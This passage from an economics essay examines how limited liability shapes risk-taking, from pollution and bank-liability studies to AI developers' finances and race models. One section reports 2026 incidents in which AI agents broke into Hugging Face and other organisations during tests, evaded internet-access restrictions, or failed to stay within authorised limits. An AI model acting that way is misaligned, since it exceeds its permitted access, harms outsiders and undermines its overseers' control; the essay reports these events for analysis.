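In 1998 the Supreme Court adopted a narrow nationwide rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* for when parent companies are liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling gave parents more protection in regions whose courts had been strict and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared chemical emissions from plants in the two kinds of region between 1994 and 2003, including plants with the same parent. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

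Plants in the regions where parents gained protection increased their pollution of the ground by 5 to 9 per cent over the next five years. They also became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to change their production processes to reduce waste, a drop of less than one percentage point because plants rarely made such changes anyway. The increase in pollution came mostly from less solvent subsidiaries. The ruling mattered less for solvent ones, which would have to pay for their own cleanup.

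Here, protecting owners from losses led to more pollution without measurably changing output or employment. Investors apparently recognised the benefit to parent companies, because shares in those most affected by the case rose about 1 per cent around the time of the oral arguments.

Plants report their own emissions, though the agency audits the reports and penalises false ones. The study also measured pounds of chemicals instead of illness or damage, and other environmental rules applied throughout. It therefore shows the effect of making one protection somewhat stronger, not the effect of limited liability as a whole. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions for each added layer of subsidiaries. That is only a correlation, and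 companies may add layers because their business already pollutes heavily.

### Bankers with more of their own money at stake

Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose the value of their shares and owe up to that amount again, usually measured by the shares' face value. In the earlier example, where the bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 95, the owners gain 3.28 by switching to riskier assets. If they had to cover the first 5 of any loss to depositors, they would gain only 1.99, the same as if they had invested 10 instead of 5. This assumes that the shareholders can pay when the bank fails.

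In 2001, Richard Grossman compared state banks in states with and without double liability. Banks under double liability generally took less risk, though this difference was not apparent in periods of widespread financial distress. States chose their own rules, so some of the difference could come from other bank regulations in cautious states. Double liability is also harder to collect in a widespread crisis, because many shareholders lose their wealth at once.

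A 2021 study by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran avoids part of this difficulty. It covers New England between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose personal property if his bank failed. States were changing their marriage laws so that a husband's creditors could no longer take his wife's property. A banker who married after the change had less to lose than one who had married before it, even if their banks were otherwise alike.

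Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, and were more likely to break lending rules and keep renewing doubtful loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich, as we would expect if the protected property explained the difference. The researchers found no evidence that the weaker liability increased investment in the surrounding county.

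### Frequent accidents and rare catastrophes

Oil producers, chemical companies and bankers all took more risk when they had less to lose, or less risk when they had more. Because the legal changes went in both directions, a general trend towards safety or recklessness cannot easily explain all the results. The responses were also strongest where the theory predicts, such as among small operators, parent companies of weak subsidiaries and bankers with rich wives. This is good evidence that a cap on losses affects how much care people take.

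The effect ranges from less than a tenth for ground pollution to about two-thirds for orphan wells. That gap is not surprising, because besides raising the cost of failure, the Texas law also brought in insurers who could judge each operator beforehand, and it drove out many of the operators they judged worst.

These studies cover harms frequent enough to be counted. A catastrophe that a firm might cause once in a thousand years will almost never appear in ten years of data, so we can't infer from these studies how much care owners would take to prevent one. There are reasons to expect liability to work less well for such events.

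Suppose a firm worth 10 has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing damage of 100,000, and could halve that chance by spending 1. The spending would prevent average damage of 50 but save the firm's owners only 0.005. Making a controller with a fortune of 1,000 liable as well would raise the saving to about 0.5, still less than the cost. The firm and its controller would need about 2,000 in total before the precaution paid for itself. LoPucki's remedy would therefore work least well against the future disasters that concern him, from sources such as virus laboratories and artificial intelligence, because even very rich controllers could pay only a small part of the damage.

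Compulsory insurance has a similar limit. Simkovic notes that insurers prefer risks they have historical data on, and that a large enough loss can leave the insurer itself unable to pay. In 2008 AIG and several specialist bond insurers had taken on so many related mortgage risks that they needed government support. Requiring firms to hold more assets would give them more to lose, but it would also keep out smaller competitors, and no realistic requirement would cover the largest disasters.

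Regulators can instead require care before anything goes wrong, which works even if nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. But they have to know which precautions to require, and firms often learn about a danger before regulators do. In the 1950s, many tobacco company scientists believed that smoking was harmful, yet as late as 1999 the industry publicly denied that anyone had proved it.

Simkovic proposes charging firms for limited liability, partly to reveal what they know about their own risks. If most companies in an industry paid the charge instead of accepting unlimited liability, regulators would learn that those companies considered their industry dangerous. But he recognises that a risky firm might still choose unlimited liability to avoid attention, because it would never pay the full cost of a disaster either way.

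## Do AI developers hold this kind of payoff?

The companies that build the most capable AI models hope for very large profits from them, and some also warn that the models could do harm on an enormous scale. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argued that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who have no say bear most of the risk. This gives developers the incentive of a judgment-proof firm only if five things are true:

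1. The owners can lose only what they have put into the company.
2. The company could plausibly do more harm than it could pay for.
3. Working faster, or taking more risk, raises the chance of a very large gain.
4. The people who make the decisions hold shares or similar claims.
5. No price, law or regulator makes the company take the unpaid harm into account.

### A fast course and a cautious one

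Suppose a developer can work cautiously, which makes it worth 100 for certain, or fast, with the results below.

| Result of working fast | Chance | Value of the firm | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large success | 50% | 300 | 0 |
| Ordinary result | 45% | 100 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Average | | 195 | 500 |

The owners prefer the fast course because it makes the firm worth 195 on average. But it costs other people 500 on average, so everyone together loses 305 instead of gaining 100.

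The owners would be indifferent between working fast and working cautiously if a catastrophe cost them 1,900 in addition to the firm. A 5 per cent chance of paying 1,900 costs 95 on average, which is exactly what they gain by working fast. That sum is less than a fifth of the harm, but 19 times the value of the cautious firm. A court could order the firm to pay it, but the firm would have nothing left after the catastrophe.

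The chance of catastrophe hardly affects the owners' choice. Even if catastrophe were as likely as success and the ordinary result never happened, the firm would be worth 150 on average and the owners would still work fast. But the danger makes the fast course worse for everyone together. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 per cent, and the ordinary result correspondingly more likely, the fast course would be better for them too.

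The example also leaves out the benefit to customers. If a large success were worth an extra 1,000 to them, the fast course would be worth 195 to everyone combined, and caution would be a mistake unless it also benefited customers substantially. Someone who thinks AI developers should move fast may therefore accept this whole account of their incentives and disagree only about the numbers.

### What developers could pay

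The cap on owners' losses is the easiest of the five to establish, because the leading developers are companies with limited liability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Someone who bought at that price can lose at most $83 per share, however much harm Claude causes others.

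Whether the harm could exceed what a developer can pay is more a matter of judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or spreading by itself, was 21.5 per cent.

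The researchers say these are summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Their definition also includes harms that no court could price, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. But the argument requires only a plausible chance of harm on this scale. If courts awarded $5 million for each of a million deaths, damages would total $5 trillion, more than twice investors' valuation of either Anthropic or OpenAI.

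Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether a much smaller liability of $20 billion would bankrupt AI developers. This is roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling such insurance but did not fund the research.) He found it extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. He thought it could well bankrupt many of the start-ups, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

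His figures date from the middle of 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown enormously since then.

| Developer | Mid-2025, according to Trout | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Value $300 billion; revenue $3.7 billion in 2024 | Value $1.25 trillion; revenue $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Anthropic | Value about $60 billion; revenue about $2 billion a year | Value $1.5 trillion at its offering price; revenue $17 billion in the third quarter |
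| xAI | Value $80 billion; revenue about $100 million a year | Part of SpaceX, which had a value of $1.77 trillion in June |

The newer figures for OpenAI come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Those for Anthropic's revenue and SpaceX's value come from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

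Cash matters more than market value here, since a company's shares would probably collapse after a disaster. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the filing for its public share offering, cited in the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The offering then raised about $79 billion, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports another $26 billion from a private share sale. Both companies could now pay $20 billion several times over, so Trout's doubts about them are out of date. His conclusion probably still holds for much smaller firms such as Imbue, whose annual revenue was under $10 million when he wrote.

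Neither company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale the experts had in mind. The victims would also have to share the money with the company's other creditors. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $130 billion in cash and owes $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts and $1 trillion to victims. If all the claims rank equally, the victims receive $100 billion, a tenth of what they are owed.

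For xAI, Trout also counted the fortune of its founder, Elon Musk, which he put at $374 billion. But limited liability protects that fortune. SpaceX now owns xAI, and if it keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary, victims ordinarily couldn't claim SpaceX's rockets and satellites either.

### Why Trout thinks other problems matter more

Trout expected inability to pay to be the main distortion in the AI industry, but concluded that it was not. He thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free probably matter at least as much. He guesses that neither Musk nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion.

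That guess seems right, but the five-part argument also predicts it. In the example, the owners change course only if they face an extra liability of 1,900. An extra liability of 20 reduces the average value of the fast course from 195 to 194. Trout was asking how much good insurance could do, so it made sense to stop at the most that insurers could cover. His result shows that $20 billion of cover would make little difference to the largest developers, but not that they could pay for the worst harm they might do.

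### What a developer gains by going faster

A better model can quickly bring in a lot of money. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the disappointing debut of its successor, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The gains could become much larger. thezvi interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

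However, leads in this industry may not last. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic's June lead over OpenAI and xAI as possibly fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI projects. thezvi thought Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI by the third quarter. A lead of a few months is worth far less than a permanent one, so the prize may be smaller than developers hope.

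Going faster does not always mean taking more risk, either. Trout points out that preventing frequent model mistakes wins customers, so competition should make developers spend money on it. But precautions against a rare catastrophe attract few customers and can delay a launch. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Developers can therefore gain from taking risks, but mainly risks that their customers would not notice.

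### Who makes the decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have both control of the company and a large financial stake in it. Together they hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the seven co-founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. At that price, their whole stake is worth about $140 billion, and they would keep about $28 billion.

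The pledge reduces what the founders would personally gain from a gamble, but it may not make them more cautious, because a founder who cares about her charity benefits from a higher share price whether she keeps her shares or gives them away.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will make up a majority of Anthropic's board. The shares that let it do this pay no money, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They hold no equity that could become more valuable if the company gambled. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

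People who run AI projects inside a larger company have a weaker incentive of this kind. An executive who owns Alphabet shares profits from Google's search advertising and cloud computing as well as its AI models, so the success of one model changes her wealth much less.

### Data centres and who would bear a default

Risk-shifting against lenders requires debt, and OpenAI has had very little. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt in June 2026 and was spending only $46 million a quarter on long-term assets. OpenAI has instead promised to buy about $750 billion of computing from other companies by the end of the decade.

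Such promises work much like debt. If OpenAI's payments fell evenly over the four years starting in 2027, they would come to about $190 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $50 billion a year in November 2026, so it will need to grow very fast, raise more money or renegotiate. If only a huge success could cover the payments, OpenAI's owners might be tempted to gamble for resurrection.

Anthropic has made similar promises. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, counts about $450 billion in cloud contracts, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while thezvi's own estimate of the total is roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its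 models, but many of these costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default.

If a developer failed, its suppliers would take the first loss and their lenders might take the next. Suppose a supplier spends 100 on a data centre, 20 of its own money and 80 borrowed. The developer that was going to rent it fails, and other customers will pay only a much lower rent, so the data centre is now worth 60. The supplier loses its 20, and its lenders lose another 20. Amazon and Google could absorb such a loss more easily than the smaller companies that rent out Nvidia's chips.

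Suppliers and their lenders can set terms to protect themselves, but some suppliers may be less careful than an ordinary lender because they would also gain from a large success. Google, Amazon and Nvidia, for example, supply Anthropic and own shares in it.

A government guarantee would remove much of the lenders' remaining caution. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance chips and data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for the industry. Friar then said she had not meant to ask for one, and Altman said OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

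These denials are useful but do not rule out a rescue, because governments have rescued banks they never promised to rescue. Trout thinks governments increasingly regard the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security, which makes help after a disaster more likely. That help might be emergency services, relief for victims, or favourable loans and contracts. But he notes that a disaster could also turn the public against the industry, which would make a rescue less likely.

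Bond prices suggest that lenders are not counting on a government rescue. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi reports that its junior debt pays about 8.5 per cent. A borrower that everyone expected to be rescued would pay much less. These prices are only a partial guide to whether lenders expect a rescue, because it might favour the owners of the data centres over the developer's creditors. A backstop of the kind Friar described would protect lenders if the business failed, but it would not compensate people harmed by an AI system.

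### Do insurance, law or regulation close the gap?

Insurers could charge developers for risk in advance, but probably not for the worst risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Weil is optimistic about using liability to govern AI but lists several harms it cannot address. Election interference and other diffuse harms are unlikely to lead to a successful claim. Some harms would be so large that no one could collect the damages. A developer with few assets in the victims' country may be able to ignore a judgment there, and governments that use AI often have legal immunity. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other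 developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A victory for the groups could make developers liable for more harms, but it would not increase the amount any developer is able to pay.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

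Investors have good reason to price the risks to their own money, and the law helps them do so. Anthropic's S-1 spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it covers little of the risk to everyone else. This focus largely follows from securities law, which is meant to protect the people who buy the shares. A shareholder who reads all 93 pages can work out the chance of losing her $83, but she has no financial reason to care about any damage beyond that.

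The gap is therefore much narrower for everyday harms, which developers can pay for and customers can punish, than for rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

### A valuable company has more to lose

The most obvious objection is that companies worth more than a trillion dollars have a great deal to lose. Economists have used this franchise-value argument to explain why most insured banks do not gamble. The example already assumes that the firm loses its entire value in a catastrophe, but a more valuable firm would lose more.

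Suppose the firm is worth V if it works cautiously, and a large success still adds 200. Working fast then makes the firm worth 0.95V + 100 on average. The owners prefer caution only if V is greater than 2,000, which is ten times the gain from a large success.

Alphabet may be fairly close to that position, because it has very profitable businesses that do not depend on winning in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are different. Investors value OpenAI at about 25 times its annual revenue because they hope for something like the large success. If caution meant giving up that hope, much of the company's value would disappear anyway, so the owners have less reason to protect it by being careful.

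The potential gain may also grow with the company. A firm worth 1,000 with a chance of reaching 3,000 faces the same choice as a firm worth 100 with a chance of reaching 300. A high valuation encourages caution only if it is high compared with what the firm could still gain.

A developer's value also depends on how careful its rivals are. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Trout compares this with American nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up a body to inspect one another. Without such a body, a developer can lose its franchise no matter how careful it is, and if it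 causes the accident itself, its rivals bear part of the loss.

### Founders would suffer in a catastrophe too

Limited liability protects a founder's house and savings, but she could still die in a catastrophe. Suppose she owns 2 per cent of the firm in the example. Working fast raises the average value of her shares from 2 to 3.9. A 5 per cent chance of a personal loss she valued at 38 would cancel that gain. That loss is 19 times what her shares are worth if the firm is cautious, but most people would surely count their own death, or their children's, as a larger one.

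A founder would die too in a disaster that killed everyone, which is a strong objection to the idea that founders gamble because their losses are capped. But the objection applies only if she believes the danger is real. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, she will prefer caution only if her personal loss would be at least about 200 times the value of her shares. Trout suggests that the developer most willing to move fast is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. A founder may also think that a rival will take the same risk if she does not, so her caution would do little to protect her.

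The objection is much weaker for a disaster that founders would survive. An AI-assisted cyberattack could cost hospitals and power companies on another continent hundreds of billions of dollars without harming anyone who worked for the developer. The argument from capped losses is therefore most convincing for disasters too large for the firm to pay for but too small or too distant to threaten the people who run it.

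### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

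Outsiders bore the first losses. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and it is unclear how much either developer later repaid its victims. These incidents are poor evidence that the developers are judgment-proof, because both companies could easily have paid for damage of this size. But they do show that tests inside an AI company can harm people who never agreed to take part.

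Both developers then slowed down. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more training after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

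Neither company has published what the pauses cost, but OpenAI's revenue gives a rough idea. It grew by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter, despite the August pause, and then stopped growing. At the end of November it was running at $50 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast. That implies a forecast of about $62 billion and a shortfall of roughly $12 billion a year. People familiar with the matter blamed much of the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, not on the pauses. Even if the pauses caused the whole shortfall and it lasted a year, the lost revenue would equal about 1 per cent of OpenAI's value. The cost would be much higher if OpenAI permanently lost customers to Anthropic.

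A company with capped losses would also make some pauses of this kind. Suppose a pause in the earlier example halves the chance of catastrophe, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and raises the chance of the ordinary result by the same amount. The firm's average value rises from 195 to 197.5, so its owners will accept a pause that costs less than 2.5, or a little over 1 per cent of the firm's value. The same pause saves other people 250 on average. One would therefore expect a short, cheap pause both from a company that cares about outsiders and from one that cares only about its franchise.

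Longer pauses would be more informative, and Anthropic has given mixed signals about whether it would make them. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would hold back a particular model until it was safe. Holding back one model would still cost money, but much less than falling behind permanently.

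The pauses give limited support to the franchise-value reply. They show that developers will give up some revenue after an incident that could bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. But most of the pauses came after agents had broken out of their limits, and a catastrophe might come without such a warning. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. However, a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for its customers' sake alone.

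## How a race for a large prize adds to the incentive

The earlier example of a developer choosing between working fast and working cautiously left out rivals. Rivals make caution less attractive, because another company may reach the prize first. This pressure and the cap on losses can each push a company to take risks without the other.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra 2 by hurrying, but hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost society 10,000, but the developer can lose only the 100 it is worth. Hurrying therefore adds an expected loss of 100 for society but only 1 for the developer, so the developer hurries. It would not hurry if it had to bear the whole loss. Now suppose hurrying also lets the developer arrive before a rival and earn 150 that the rival would otherwise have earned. The developer then hurries even if it bears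 the whole loss. Society still loses, because the 150 only moves from one company to the other.

### Why a company that is behind may gamble

A contest can reward risk even if nobody has borrowed money or has limited liability, because a company that comes second gets the same whether it loses narrowly or badly. Suppose two companies are building models, and the company with the higher-scoring model wins a prize of 100. The leader's model will score 80. The laggard can use a proven method that will score 70, or an untried one that has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 30. The untried method has a lower average score, 48, but it gives the laggard a 30 per cent chance of the prize instead of none. The leader has the opposite incentive, because if its rival is going to score 70, it is certain to win by playing safe.

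Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, set out conditions under which the leader in a long race picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. He compared this to the idea in sport that a losing side has nothing to lose. In the working-paper version of Anderson and Cabral's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2007), players can change only the variance of their progress, not its average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* likewise finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to choose the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average.

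A laggard may also choose a worse path because it differs from the leader's. Suppose the leader's approach has a 60 per cent chance of working. A laggard that copies it will advance only when the leader does, so it will never catch up. If it tries an unrelated approach with a 30 per cent chance of working, it has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding while the leader fails. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, found that laggards in such races accept a less promising path for this reason, and that the leader therefore tends to pull further ahead.

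These results are theoretical and concern risk to the company's own progress. An untried method that fails may hurt nobody else. The risk extends to outsiders when a company that is behind can catch up by skipping safety tests or training a model it does not know how to control.

### How a laggard differs from an insolvent bank

A laggard is like the insolvent thrifts that gambled for resurrection, because playing safe would leave either with nothing. But the thrifts gambled with insured deposits, while a laggard usually has to spend its shareholders' money. If the untried method in the example cost an extra 40, the laggard's owners would refuse it, because it would win them only 30 on average. The owners of an insolvent thrift would have taken the same gamble, because the deposit insurer would have covered the 40.

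A follower in a race can also give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a follower competes hard if it has some chance of jumping ahead. If the leader can be sure of keeping its lead, the follower should quit, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. An insolvent thrift had no such reason to close as long as depositors kept sending it money.

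A company that is behind may also have other businesses to protect, as Google does. The comparison with an insolvent bank works best for a start-up whose value depends almost entirely on winning and that is spending money its suppliers or lenders will lose if it fails.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), is the starting point for much of the formal work on AI races. In their model, each team gives up some speed to take precautions. The fastest team wins, and its precautions alone determine the chance of disaster.

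Suppose one team is 20 points ahead and the loser gets nothing. Disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions. Each point of precaution slows a team by one point and, if that team wins, makes disaster one percentage point less likely. If the leader takes 60 points of precaution, the laggard can win by taking slightly fewer than 40. The leader then has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and the laggard cuts again, until the laggard has no precautions left to cut. The leader wins with 20 points of precaution and an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

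The race is safer if the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Suppose the loser gets half as much as the winner, as long as no disaster occurs. If the leader takes 40 points of precaution, the laggard gets a fifth of the prize on average by staying behind, and can't do better by undercutting the leader. The leader can then keep its 40 points, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

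Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of the disaster has no effect at all on the decision to race. In a simplified version of his model, a catastrophe happens with probability q and costs each company D, whichever of them caused it. Otherwise, the company that deploys its AI first gets W and the follower gets S. Leaving aside the cost of deployment, their average payoffs are:

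Leader: (1 − q) × W − q × D

Follower: (1 − q) × S − q × D

Leader's advantage: (1 − q) × (W − S)

D is missing from the last line because both companies bear the same expected loss from it. Suppose W is 100, S is zero and q is 10 per cent. If D is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 100. If D is 10,000, the leader expects to lose 910 and the follower 1,000. Going first is better by 90 in both cases.

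A company with no rival, by contrast, would need a prize of at least 111 before it risked losing 1,000, and at least 1,111 before it risked losing 10,000. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back can expect to survive, so a worse war is a stronger deterrent. In his AI race, holding back gives no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

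The cancellation depends on q being the same whether a company goes first or waits. If the danger is q₁ when it goes first and q₂ when it waits, the advantage of going first becomes:

(1 − q₁) × W − (1 − q₂) × S − (q₁ − q₂) × D

Suppose waiting lowers the danger from 10 to 9 per cent, perhaps because the rival needs longer to finish and spends that time on safety research. With the same prizes, going first is worth 90 − 0.01 × D more than waiting, so a company that stands to lose more than 9,000 will wait. Tan's equations assume that more time spent on safety research makes a safe system more likely, but they compare the leader and the follower after the same amount of research, so they leave out any safety gained by waiting.

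D can also make a company race harder. If the company thinks its rival is less careful and would create a 12 per cent danger, going first is worth 90 + 0.02 × D, or 290 when D is 10,000. Tan calls the extra 0.02 × D the saviour premium and thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race this way, but they cannot all be right that their own company is the most careful.

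D includes only what the company itself would lose, not what everyone would lose, and limited liability caps that amount. If the owners can lose at most 1,000, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth only 10 to them, while going first gains them 90. The race makes speed more valuable, and the cap keeps D too small to outweigh that gain.

Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. In their two-player model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. An invented example shows how this can be consistent with the cancellation. If two companies both hold back, they safely share a prize of 100. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. If either or both race, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which nobody gets the prize and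 each company loses D.

| | D is 100 | D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, −10 for the other | −10 for the racer, −100 for the other |
| Both race | 35 each | −55 each |

When D is 100, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When D is 1,000, each does better by racing only if its rival does. If its rival races, a company gains 45 by racing too, whether D is 100 or 1,000, which is Tan's cancellation. But a larger D can stop either company from being the first to race.

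Tan accepts much of this. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while he assumes the rival is already racing. They therefore disagree mainly about whether companies already in a race can still return to restraint.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI developers to pace the frontier, which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

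In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Each company can race, slow down or pause at any time, and can respond to the other. A leader that pauses therefore makes both companies safer. Tan's equations leave out this possibility.

Suppose that a company's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, there is no danger, but their profits grow by about 5 per cent a year instead of 10.

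| Danger from racing, per year | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or slowing down together |
| Above 10% | Slowing down together, but not permanent racing |

The upper limit is 10 per cent because a company that slows down alone gives up half the growth that comes from its own progress. Above that level, it is worth slowing down for a while even if the rival keeps racing. Between the limits, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

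This result gives more reason for hope than Tan's, but it assumes that the companies start close to the level that safety research can handle. If they are already far beyond it, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up. Nobody knows how to measure how far today's models are from that level.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered companies that can see only the models their rivals have released, so a company can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. In the example, if the danger is 6 per cent a year and companies discount future profits at 20 per cent a year, they can sustain a joint slowdown only when the delay between developing and releasing a model is less than about 17 months.

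Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals could make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only cut corners. The result differs in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

Slowing down is even harder when more companies are racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts more of them to speed. Above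 a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies race in this situation because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's argument, but in this model, if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals slow down too. By the same reasoning, companies have a selfish motive to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut back on safety.

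Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. According to UChicago Harris, when there are only a few, they may put some of the extra resources into safety and so lower the risk.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

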